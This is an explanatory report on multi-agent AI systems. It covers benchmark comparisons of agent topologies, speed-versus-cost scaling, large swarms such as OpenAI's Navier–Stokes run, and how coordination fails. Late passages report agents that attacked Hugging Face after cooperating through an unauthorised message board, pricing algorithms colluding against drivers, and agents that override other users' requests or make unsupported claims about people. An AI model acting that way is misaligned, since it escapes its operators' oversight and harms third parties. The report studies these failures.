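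Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names two other ways a group might gain. One is an outside check, such as a program's tests, that rejects most of the wrong changes agents make to each other's work. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same check. The other is a mixture of models that make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on web searches and found little benefit. On average, mixed groups with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower than groups of only the stronger model, while mixed groups without an orchestrator scored 2 points higher. But most of these mixtures paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company, so they tested the effect of unequal ability more than the effect of making different mistakes.

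### Results on tasks that need tools

Kim and colleagues' main experiment tests agents that use tools and have to collect information as they go, which Tran and Kiela left out. Its 260 configurations combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five designs (a single agent and the four topologies). One of the models was no longer available for the last two benchmarks.

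The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and how much the best and worst topologies changed it. The changes are relative, so +81% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best topology | Worst topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
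| BrowseComp-Plus | Web searches | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

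Across all benchmarks and topologies, using a group of agents instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but groups did much better on financial analysis.

The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the companies' official filings, and used its remaining turns to follow one lead after another, without covering enough of the topic. With an orchestrator, one agent researched the regulatory news, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations. None needed the others' results to start.

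One of the planning tasks was to make a diorite wall, a kind of stone block. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall, in three turns. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was useful. In tasks like this, each move also changes what is available for the next one, so agents can do almost nothing in parallel.

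The results for software fit Yan's argument that separate agents make conflicting decisions when they write code, though most of the losses on SWE-bench Verified are too small to be strong evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

To match the budgets, Kim and colleagues capped the total number of iterations, and they state that every design used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but some of their other figures do not fit this. The single agent and the centralised group had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the single agent achieved about three times as much success per thousand tokens. The group must have used about three times as many tokens.

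Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sensibly proposes counting a group's gain only if the single agent had at least as many resources, and a group's failure only if the single agent had no more. By this rule, the losses on planning count even if the groups used more tokens. The gain on financial analysis is less certain, because some of it may have come from the extra computing, though probably not all of it, since the same extra computing brought almost no gain on web searches or office tasks.

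### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task set. This is plausible because a strong single agent leaves fewer failures to correct, while coordination takes as much work as before. The weakest model they tested on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano, solved 1 task in 20 alone and 7 in 20 under an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 14 in 20 to 10.

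The figure of 45% comes from a regression, a statistical formula fitted to the success rates of all the configurations. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that rate more agents should help, and above it they should hurt.

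Both numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well to either side of 45%. The 0.236 is statistically significant in the simplest analysis (p = 0.004), but not when the analysis accounts for the configurations coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result that remains significant in this stricter analysis is that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do better, which is unsurprising and does not establish a threshold.

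Two of the study's results also go against the 45% threshold. The decentralised group did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, even though single agents already completed 63% of them. OpenAI's models completed 46.5% of the financial tasks alone and 79% under an orchestrator. The news site VentureBeat quotes Xin Liu, one of the researchers, as saying that tasks that divide naturally will keep benefiting from groups however capable the models become. The financial results are consistent with this. The threshold did correctly fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two benchmarks added last. It seems reasonable to treat 45% as a rough warning for tasks that are hard to divide.

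Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of debate that suggests one reason why strong agents might gain less. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents are right, the next round changes that fraction by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is zero when p = a / (a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the balance is at 75%. Agents that start at 60% improve towards 75%, and agents that start at 90% get worse until they approach 75% from above. The model assumes that an agent is equally easy to persuade however many of its colleagues are right, which is unlikely to be strictly true. Agents do talk each other into mistakes, though. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on exam questions with the same small Llama model, debates ended with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time,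 compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately.

### What "17.2 times" measures

VentureBeat reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, though many readers will take it that way. Single agents in the study failed on about 53% of tasks on average, so a group that failed every task would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high.

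Kim and colleagues use two measures with similar names. The 17.2 is a trace-level measure. It estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work results when errors spread through the group. The task-level measure is the ratio of the two failure rates:

(1 − group's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

On the planning tasks, independent agents failed almost twice as often as a single agent (a ratio of 0.830 / 0.432, or 1.9). On financial analysis, centralised agents failed a little over half as often as a single agent (0.369 / 0.651, or 0.57). Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio. The average success rates in their summary imply 1.18 for independent agents and about 1.0 for each of the other topologies.

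The trace-level figures also explain little about which groups succeed. In the regression, error amplification has no significant effect by itself (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Its combination with the single agent's success rate is significant (p = 0.022, or 0.030 in the stricter test), which would mean that errors that spread do more harm where a single agent already does well. But Kim and colleagues use one value of error amplification per topology for all six benchmarks, so the regression cannot easily separate the effect of spreading errors from other differences between topologies.

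Counts of each type of error give better evidence that checking helps. Single agents lost track of a fact they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, independent agents in 24%, and agents with an orchestrator in 8%. More channels of communication also introduce errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised groups, 3.2% in decentralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid groups. They may partly explain why the hybrid topology did no better on average than the centralised or decentralised one, despite having every channel the others have.

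### How far the results generalise

Much of the advice in circulation comes from an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper, which covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks. A VentureBeat article based on that version quotes Yubin Kim, the lead author, as recommending single agents for work that involves more than about ten tools. Only one benchmark in the study, the office tasks, has more than ten tools (it has 16), and the decentralised group beat the single agent on it. In the later version, the statistical link between tools and inefficient groups is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks (p = 0.205).

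The later version added two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which broaden the evidence, but the results from each are weak evidence on their own. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark, so a typical success rate has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also propose using their regression to choose a design in advance. In cross-validation, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the measures of overhead, messages, redundancy and error amplification together add very little. The full formula is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores, and it picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. However, those configurations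 came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it, and it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had not seen.

Newer models have since replaced all nine in the main experiment. Kim and colleagues tried the formula on three later ones (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), using the web searches. For each model, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid topology would be best. The three models score the same on the formula's index of general capability, yet the best group improved on a single agent by 7% for GPT-5.2 and by about 40% for each of the Gemini models. A small trial of both designs on the actual task is likely to guide a developer with a current model better than the formula.

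## What adding more agents buys, and whether their organisation should be designed or learned

The groups in those experiments had only a few agents. Companies now also run swarms, which are large groups of agents, usually copies of one model, that organise much of their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. A swarm like this might find things that one agent never would, or it might only find sooner what one agent would eventually find, in which case a customer willing to wait could save money by using one agent.

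### Speed and what it costs

Economists who study teamwork have a formula for how much sooner a larger workforce finishes a job. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University whom Understanding AI quotes, has applied it to AI agents. N agents finish a task about

N^λ

times as fast as one agent, where λ (lambda) measures how well the task divides. At λ = 1, the work divides perfectly and 100 agents are 100 times as fast. At λ = 0, the extra agents add nothing. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it is lower when workers get in each other's way.

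Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which is close to economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, a hundred agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. They would also use 100 times as much computing per hour, so each result would take N^(1−λ), or 4 to 10, times as much computing. A job that takes one agent 100 hours would take a hundred agents 4 to 10 hours, and would use 400 to 1,000 agent-hours instead of 100.

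As reported by Understanding AI, the results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the company's report on its tests of the model) fit this pattern. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and gains beyond that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) had six agents plan routes for robots that share a floor. The team finished its search about twice as fast as a single agent, which implies a λ of about 0.4. Ilin and Richtárik did not expect the team to save money, and compare it to a construction crew, which costs more in total than a single builder.

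In some fields, working faster can lead to greater ability. If a swarm gets through more AI experiments, its developers may have a better model sooner, though the swarm itself does not become more intelligent. Noam Brown of OpenAI does not expect a 100-fold speed-up of AI research any time soon, but he does not rule out a threefold one. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese account of an interview with Brown, he thinks the main obstacle is that many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.

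The formula also does not apply to a task that one agent would never finish, because it compares a group's time with the time one agent would need.

### Results that separate agents did not reach

The best evidence that such tasks exist comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. It compared teams of communicating agents with the best result from the same number of agents working separately. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games without instructions, in which a player has to infer the rules and the goal by playing. The agents were identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that shared a log of findings and failures, with no orchestrator or assigned roles. Each was instructed to try a different approach, and to adopt another agent's only after seeing clearly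 better results from it.

Teams of five agents solved a game in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. The team used nearly twice as many tokens as the five separate agents, but matching its success rate would take 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

Single agents failed the game LP85 in all 64 trials, while teams of five solved it in 65% of theirs. The difference is unlikely to be luck. Sixty-four failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate at least one of five separate agents would succeed only about 21% of the time. Even with five times the usual number of moves, a single agent completed each level of the game in at most 10% of trials.

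Most of the 25 games were too hard for Sonnet 4.6 in any arrangement, and teams of five solved only four of them at all. Working in a team did let Sonnet 4.6 solve games that it could not solve alone, but newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark without a team.

A packing problem shows more clearly how the agents helped each other. They had to write a program that fits irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle, and the score was the average share of the rectangle that the pieces filled. Twenty teams of three and 60 single agents each had three hours, so both groups had the same total agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894, and the best single agent scored 0.883.

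In the winning run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow to gain much from the idea. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message alone, made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece, and passed 0.90. A third agent then counted the walls of the rectangle as contact too. The best single agent also tried the contact method but did not get nearly as far in three hours.

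Adding agents brings these gains only if each agent has enough resources to explore by itself and can tell whether another agent's idea is an improvement. When five agents had to share the number of moves allotted to one, they never got past the first level of LP85 and did worse than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where partial solutions are hard to rank, teams of two beat a single attempt but not two separate attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that this difficulty in judging ideas explains many earlier failures of debate, in which agents have little to check each other's claims against.

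The information argument for a single agent does not apply to these tasks, because every game move and every program test produces evidence that no agent had before.

### One large team or several small ones

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how best to group 100 agents that each work for 12 hours. The 12 tasks ranged from speeding up graphics-chip programs to writing formal proofs, and each had a scoring program that could pick out the best attempt. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Agents in the same team shared a forum and had no roles or manager.

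A budget of B agents pays for N = B/k teams of k agents. If the scores of such teams are roughly normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of the N teams should score on average

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred.

When classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51, or about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54, or about 92. The formula predicts an advantage of 13% for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. One team of 100 produces only one score, so it can win only if its average is very high.

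Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. Much of that average comes from one task, formalising a theorem, where the teams' score was almost three times as high. Without that task, the average advantage is about 12%.

The ten small teams also beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. Agents in large teams may copy each other until they all settle on one solution. This comparison rests on less evidence, because the large teams had one to five runs per size. Their forum index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped them.

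On the graph task, adding a second agent helped more than doubling one agent's time. A single agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. A team of two working for 6 hours used the same 12 agent-hours and scored 5.4 points above the single agent's 6-hour average. The team also beat separate 6-hour runs on an equal budget, which teams of two on Terminal-Bench did not.

Wang and colleagues also compared teams of Qwen agents with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal dollar cost. Ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. On a budget equal to the cost of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks, so a group of cheaper agents can sometimes replace a better model.

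*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) found an optimum of about eight agents for building web applications when the agents had fixed job titles. This result needs more caution, since the study measured tokens per agent, which can fall simply because each agent has less to do. Total token use kept rising with the number of agents, and the measure does not cover the quality of the software.

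### Coding teams that were better but slower

In software development, by contrast, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* that teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote better programs than a single agent, at three to seven times the cost. They gave agents a working program without its source code and asked them to write a new one that behaves the same way. In each team, a lead agent handed out tasks to workers, typically four or five.

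The teams also took longer than a single agent, about 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead waited for its workers and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when it kept working. They spent more money and time to get a better result, which is the reverse of what λ describes. However, Samway and colleagues did not match budgets, so a single agent that made several attempts might have closed some of the gap.

The workers were most useful before anyone wrote code. A lead that used them only to investigate the program and make a plan, then did the rest itself, matched a lead that delegated every stage, at half the cost. A Sol lead with planners running on the cheaper model GPT-5.6 Luna achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of its extra cost. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the result was worse than a single Sol agent's.

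Beyond four workers, adding coders and testers helped little, but adding planners continued to help. This fits Anthropic and Yan's earlier distinction between looking things up, which is easy to divide among agents, and writing parts that have to agree. However, on a benchmark that supplied the files and function outlines in advance, workers helped most by writing code, because much of the planning was already done.

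### A search for vulnerabilities

A larger group can also search more widely. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and had them review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned separate agents to particular sections of the projects' core code.

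With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the group's vulnerabilities were outside the core code, where the separate agents were not looking. Within the core code, both used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

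Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. Using both methods makes sense for someone who wants to find as many as possible. We can't tell from the experiment how much the forum contributed, because the group, unlike the separate agents, was also free to choose where to search. A fairer comparison would give the separate agents the same freedom.

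### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether their solutions in three dimensions always remain smooth, which is one of its Millennium Prize Problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the solutions can break down. The agents wrote the proof in a language that a computer can check.

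The agents used about 130 billion tokens, by 许's account. They sent about 2.7 million messages, according to *The Dot and the Swarm*, an October 2026 post on One Useful Thing by the management researcher Ethan Mollick. With 10,000 agents, that averages about three messages per agent per hour. It also averages 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents evidently did most of their thinking between messages.

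If Ord's range held for this model and for so many agents, which is a large assumption, the swarm worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent. A single agent would then have needed one to six years. OpenAI has no comparison that could test this. Brown said in September that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried because such runs are expensive.

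Brown gave most of the credit to the model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," as quoted in Understanding AI. As the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work, he has more reason to exaggerate its contribution than to play it down. Still, his figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the proof needed both a very strong model and a way to apply 130 billion tokens in four days, the credit can't be divided into percentages.

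The agents also had some help. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between groups of agents, while Mollick says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did this. OpenAI also moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes when they began to make progress. The run is strong evidence that a swarm can apply an enormous amount of computing to one problem without becoming disorganised, but much weaker evidence that a smaller group, or a single agent with more time, would have failed.

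### The case for learned organisation

Mollick had expected that people would need to design organisations of agents as carefully as companies. He now thinks he was wrong and had overlooked the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. His main example is how little structure OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents. He also reports that Codex started three agents when he asked it for ideas for a post, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

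His explanation is that much of management deals with human problems. People compete for promotion, protect their territory and keep information to themselves, while agents mostly do not. This seems right about motives but too optimistic about information, because agents with no reason to hide what they know may still fail to pass it on, as the small Llama models did when each held a few decisive facts. Mollick says he does not know how well self-organising agents handle the long, routine work that fills most of an organisation's time.

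Brown, too, prefers learned cooperation to hand-built roles, but he says it is very difficult to train. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Agents trained together now organise themselves to suit the task. Brown attributes the change mainly to more general and more powerful models, and does not say what else OpenAI altered.

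Two experiments support this view, at least for roles and managers. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum in their teams of ten with an orchestrator that assigned all the work and collected the reports. These teams did worse than both the flat teams and separate agents on all three reported tasks, at every budget. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the flat teams' average of 76.5. The workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share discoveries only through it.

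Anthropic asked swarms of agents to build a text-based fantasy game under three prompts. One told them to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third made one agent chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

### The case for designed structure

Instructions about when to share and check work have worked better. In Samway and colleagues' tests, leads that kept working alongside their workers often acted on partial results, or finished the task before all the workers had reported. This lowered scores by about 6 points compared with teams whose leads waited. A prompt that set out the stages of the work and told the lead to collect every report before going further eliminated the difference, and teams with this prompt had the best results overall.

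*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) tested a more elaborate design. A planning model first chooses the team. Each piece of work has a responsible agent, a description of the expected result, acceptance conditions and usually a supervisor who reviews it. No other agent can build on a result until the reviewer has accepted it. The table shows how many of 117 Minecraft planning problems each arrangement solved with GPT-5.6 Luna.

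| Arrangement | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 87 | 74% |
| AutoSwarm without written acceptance conditions | 82 | 70% |
| Independent agents | 82 | 70% |
| AutoSwarm without supervisors' reviews | 72 | 62% |
| Single agent (Codex) | 71 | 61% |
| Codex with its own subagents | 69 | 59% |
| Hybrid | 61 | 52% |
| Centralised | 57 | 49% |
| Decentralised | 46 | 39% |

Reviews made the largest difference, since without them AutoSwarm did hardly better than a single agent. Codex with its own subagents, where the model decides how to delegate, is the closest arrangement in the table to self-organisation, and it brought no improvement. But Li and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, so small differences are weak evidence. AutoSwarm solved only five more problems than independent agents did, so most of its advantage over a single agent may come from making more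 attempts.

The ordinary topologies again did badly on this benchmark, as they had in Kim and colleagues' study, except for independent agents. Those had been the worst choice in that study but were now clearly better than a single agent. Evidently, one can predict little from a topology's name without knowing how the group shares its environment and submits its answer.

Some favourable results for designed systems are even weaker evidence about organisation. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) used an orchestrator to decide when workers should try a new solution, combine existing ones or verify an answer. It was 4.7 to 18.0 points more accurate than a single call to the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, but a single call uses far less computing.

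Ilin and Richtárik give a mathematical reason why checks matter. In their system, each agent can change only its own part of a shared plan, and a coordinator measures how much each proposed change would improve the whole. Two changes that each help on their own can do harm together, as when two robots both swerve into the same gap. The coordinator therefore merges changes to parts that do not affect each other, since their gains add up exactly. It can also merge other combinations after checking each one as a whole, which cut the team's search time by about 30%.

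Ilin and Richtárik prove that, under these rules, the plan approaches the best possible one to within an error that depends on how accurately each agent knows its effect on the others. In the experiments, teams without this information rarely avoided collisions. The proof assumes that whenever a plan is imperfect, some agent can improve it by acting alone, so it does not cover the common programming case in which two modules must change at once for their shared interface to work.

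The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Brown and Mollick object mainly to hand-built roles and hierarchies, and the evidence from flat teams supports them. But the flat teams also had designed rules. Park and colleagues told agents to choose different approaches and to adopt only ideas with better results. There is a fairly good case for designing such checks, but only a weak one for designing roles. Training might eventually make designed checks unnecessary too, but none of these experiments compares a model trained for group work with the same model without that training.

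Designed structure is also easier to inspect. AutoSwarm records who produced each result, who accepted it and which later work relied on it. Reading the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours. Mathematicians can check the proof without reading them, but the proof alone doesn't show how the agents found it.

That became a practical problem within a day. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that two mathematicians had been working on closely related problems with the same broad approach, which almost nobody else was pursuing. OpenAI said it had not seen their work. The mathematician Peter Woit, in *A Modest Proposal*, asked for documentation of the agents, their training data and their prompts, to settle who deserved credit and to let others use the method. Many tasks also produce nothing that a computer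 can check the way it can check a proof. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also organised themselves, and the harm came from what they did along the way.

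## How coordination fails: conflicting work, conflicting orders and collusion

Coordination can fail because agents don't cooperate when the people they act for want them to, or because they cooperate when they ought to work separately or compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into three types. Failure to cooperate is miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason not to want, usually because it harms a third party.

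### Plain cases and borderline cases

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. For example, two self-driving cars may both try to let an ambulance through, but one pulls over to the left and the other to the right. Either side would work if both cars chose it. Hammond and colleagues simulated this problem with two versions of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, one trained on American rules (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left). Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

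Agents that fish in the same lake for different owners have partly overlapping goals. Each owner gains from a larger catch, but all of them lose if the fish die out. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another (in economics, an outcome that is not Pareto-efficient). By this definition, an emptied lake is a conflict even if no agent attacked another. Agents with completely opposed goals cannot be in conflict in this sense, because one can gain only what the other loses. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark with a fishing lake, a common pasture and a pollution problem, even the most advanced of 15 models let the shared resource collapse in almost half of the runs.

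The standard example of collusion comes from markets, where customers benefit when sellers compete. Many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, and Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude at drivers' expense.

The case of the couple's two appointment agents, whose bookings both needed the same car, is harder to classify. It is miscoordination if both agents serve the household, but conflict if each serves only its own user, since each user would rather the other appointment moved. The bookings are the same in both cases, so the classification depends on the agents' goals, which the couple may never have spelled out.

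The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder still to classify. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, but they cooperated through an unauthorised message board. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this collusion, although the agents were not competitors and all worked for one company with much the same goal. The definition used by Hammond and colleagues covers them because it includes agents with shared interests whose cooperation is unwelcome. Under that definition, the label depends on what OpenAI wanted. Agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem also passed each other useful discoveries, but their cooperation was welcome.

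### Errors inside a team

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied teams whose members share a goal, including MetaGPT's imitation software company. The seven systems tested failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts read records of 150 runs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the errors into 14 types, a classification known as MAST. A language model then labelled 1,642 runs. In a comparison with the experts' labels, it found 77% of the errors they had marked.

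| Group | Share of errors | Types of error |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%), losing context (2.8%), departing from the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
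| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

A single agent could make most of these errors. The four most common types account for 53% of the total, and none of them requires a second agent. Guessing instead of asking, ignoring another agent and withholding information come closest to coordination failures in the strict sense, and together they account for less than 10%. The data cover only multi-agent systems, so they can't show how many errors came from working in a group.

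The rarer types of failure can still ruin a task. In one run, an agent that handled a phone app did not tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor did not ask, and its logins failed repeatedly.

Better organisation improved results even with the same model. In ChatDev, another simulated software company, clearer roles and a rule that gave the "CEO" agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check that the program served its overall purpose raised the rate by 15.6%. ChatDev's existing checks were superficial. Its agents had approved a chess program that compiled but had bugs when it ran, because none of them had tested it against the rules of chess.

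Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, since even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. Both design changes raised success rates, which shows that design matters, but the rates stayed low. The models, mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents get wrong.

### Colleagues that nobody asks

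Newer models still guess instead of asking. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own files and could reach the others only through messages. In the legal tasks, all the agents had the same goal, and a lead agent had to write a document while other agents held some of the material for it.

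A directory listed the other agents, but many leads contacted none of them. Leads were much more likely to make contact when the task instructions specified which agent held which document. One lead working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as missing but never asked for it, although another agent in the directory had it. Leads that did ask were more likely to finish the document before every reply had arrived if their team was larger.

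Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to decline as models became better at communicating and reasoning about others, but added that agents would still need to recognise when there was something to coordinate. The lead agents could write messages without trouble but failed to notice when one was needed.

### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic's fantasy game test measured how well much larger groups coordinated their work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to work, with a forum and a shared code repository. To change the main version of the game, an agent submitted a "pull request", a proposed change that had to be merged without conflicting with other agents' changes.

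Anthropic tracked the fraction of proposals that the agents merged and how much they shared files. If an agent wrote a fraction p of a file, other agents wrote 1 − p of it. The agent's sharing score averages 1 − p over its files, giving more weight to files that it mostly wrote itself:

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another scores 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. One that wrote a tenth of each of five files scores 0.9.

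Agents running on the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980, and both groups completed few. The fraction they merged also fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, but largely because the typical agent did not share files with others. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work, and they shared a lot only by comparison with the other models.

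Keeping files separate can be a sensible way to divide labour. Yan's rule that only one agent should write has the same purpose, and human programmers also divide a project so that they rarely edit the same lines. The sharing score does not distinguish this from agents ignoring each other. A high merge rate also does not guarantee a good product. Every model's games ran too fast or too slowly for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste.

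Giving Anthropic's agents prescribed teams and a chief executive made little difference, although ChatDev had improved when its CEO got the final say. This may be because ChatDev's workflow enforced the CEO's decision, while Anthropic only prompted its agents to take assignments from the chief executive.

### One agent for each user

Many real groups fall between a team with one goal and a set of rivals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some groups stalled as they grew.

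The remedies depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. With food orders, blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again did.

A single agent that serves all the users avoids many of these problems because it knows what each of them has asked for. The couple with one car could easily share an appointment agent, but sharing wouldn't work for two companies negotiating a contract, because each has limits it wants to hide from the other.

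Separate agents negotiating a contract can reach an agreement and still be in conflict under the definition based on Pareto efficiency. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that in 73 of 175 valid agreements, buyer and seller filed matching contracts but missed terms that would have made at least one of them better off without making the other worse off.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

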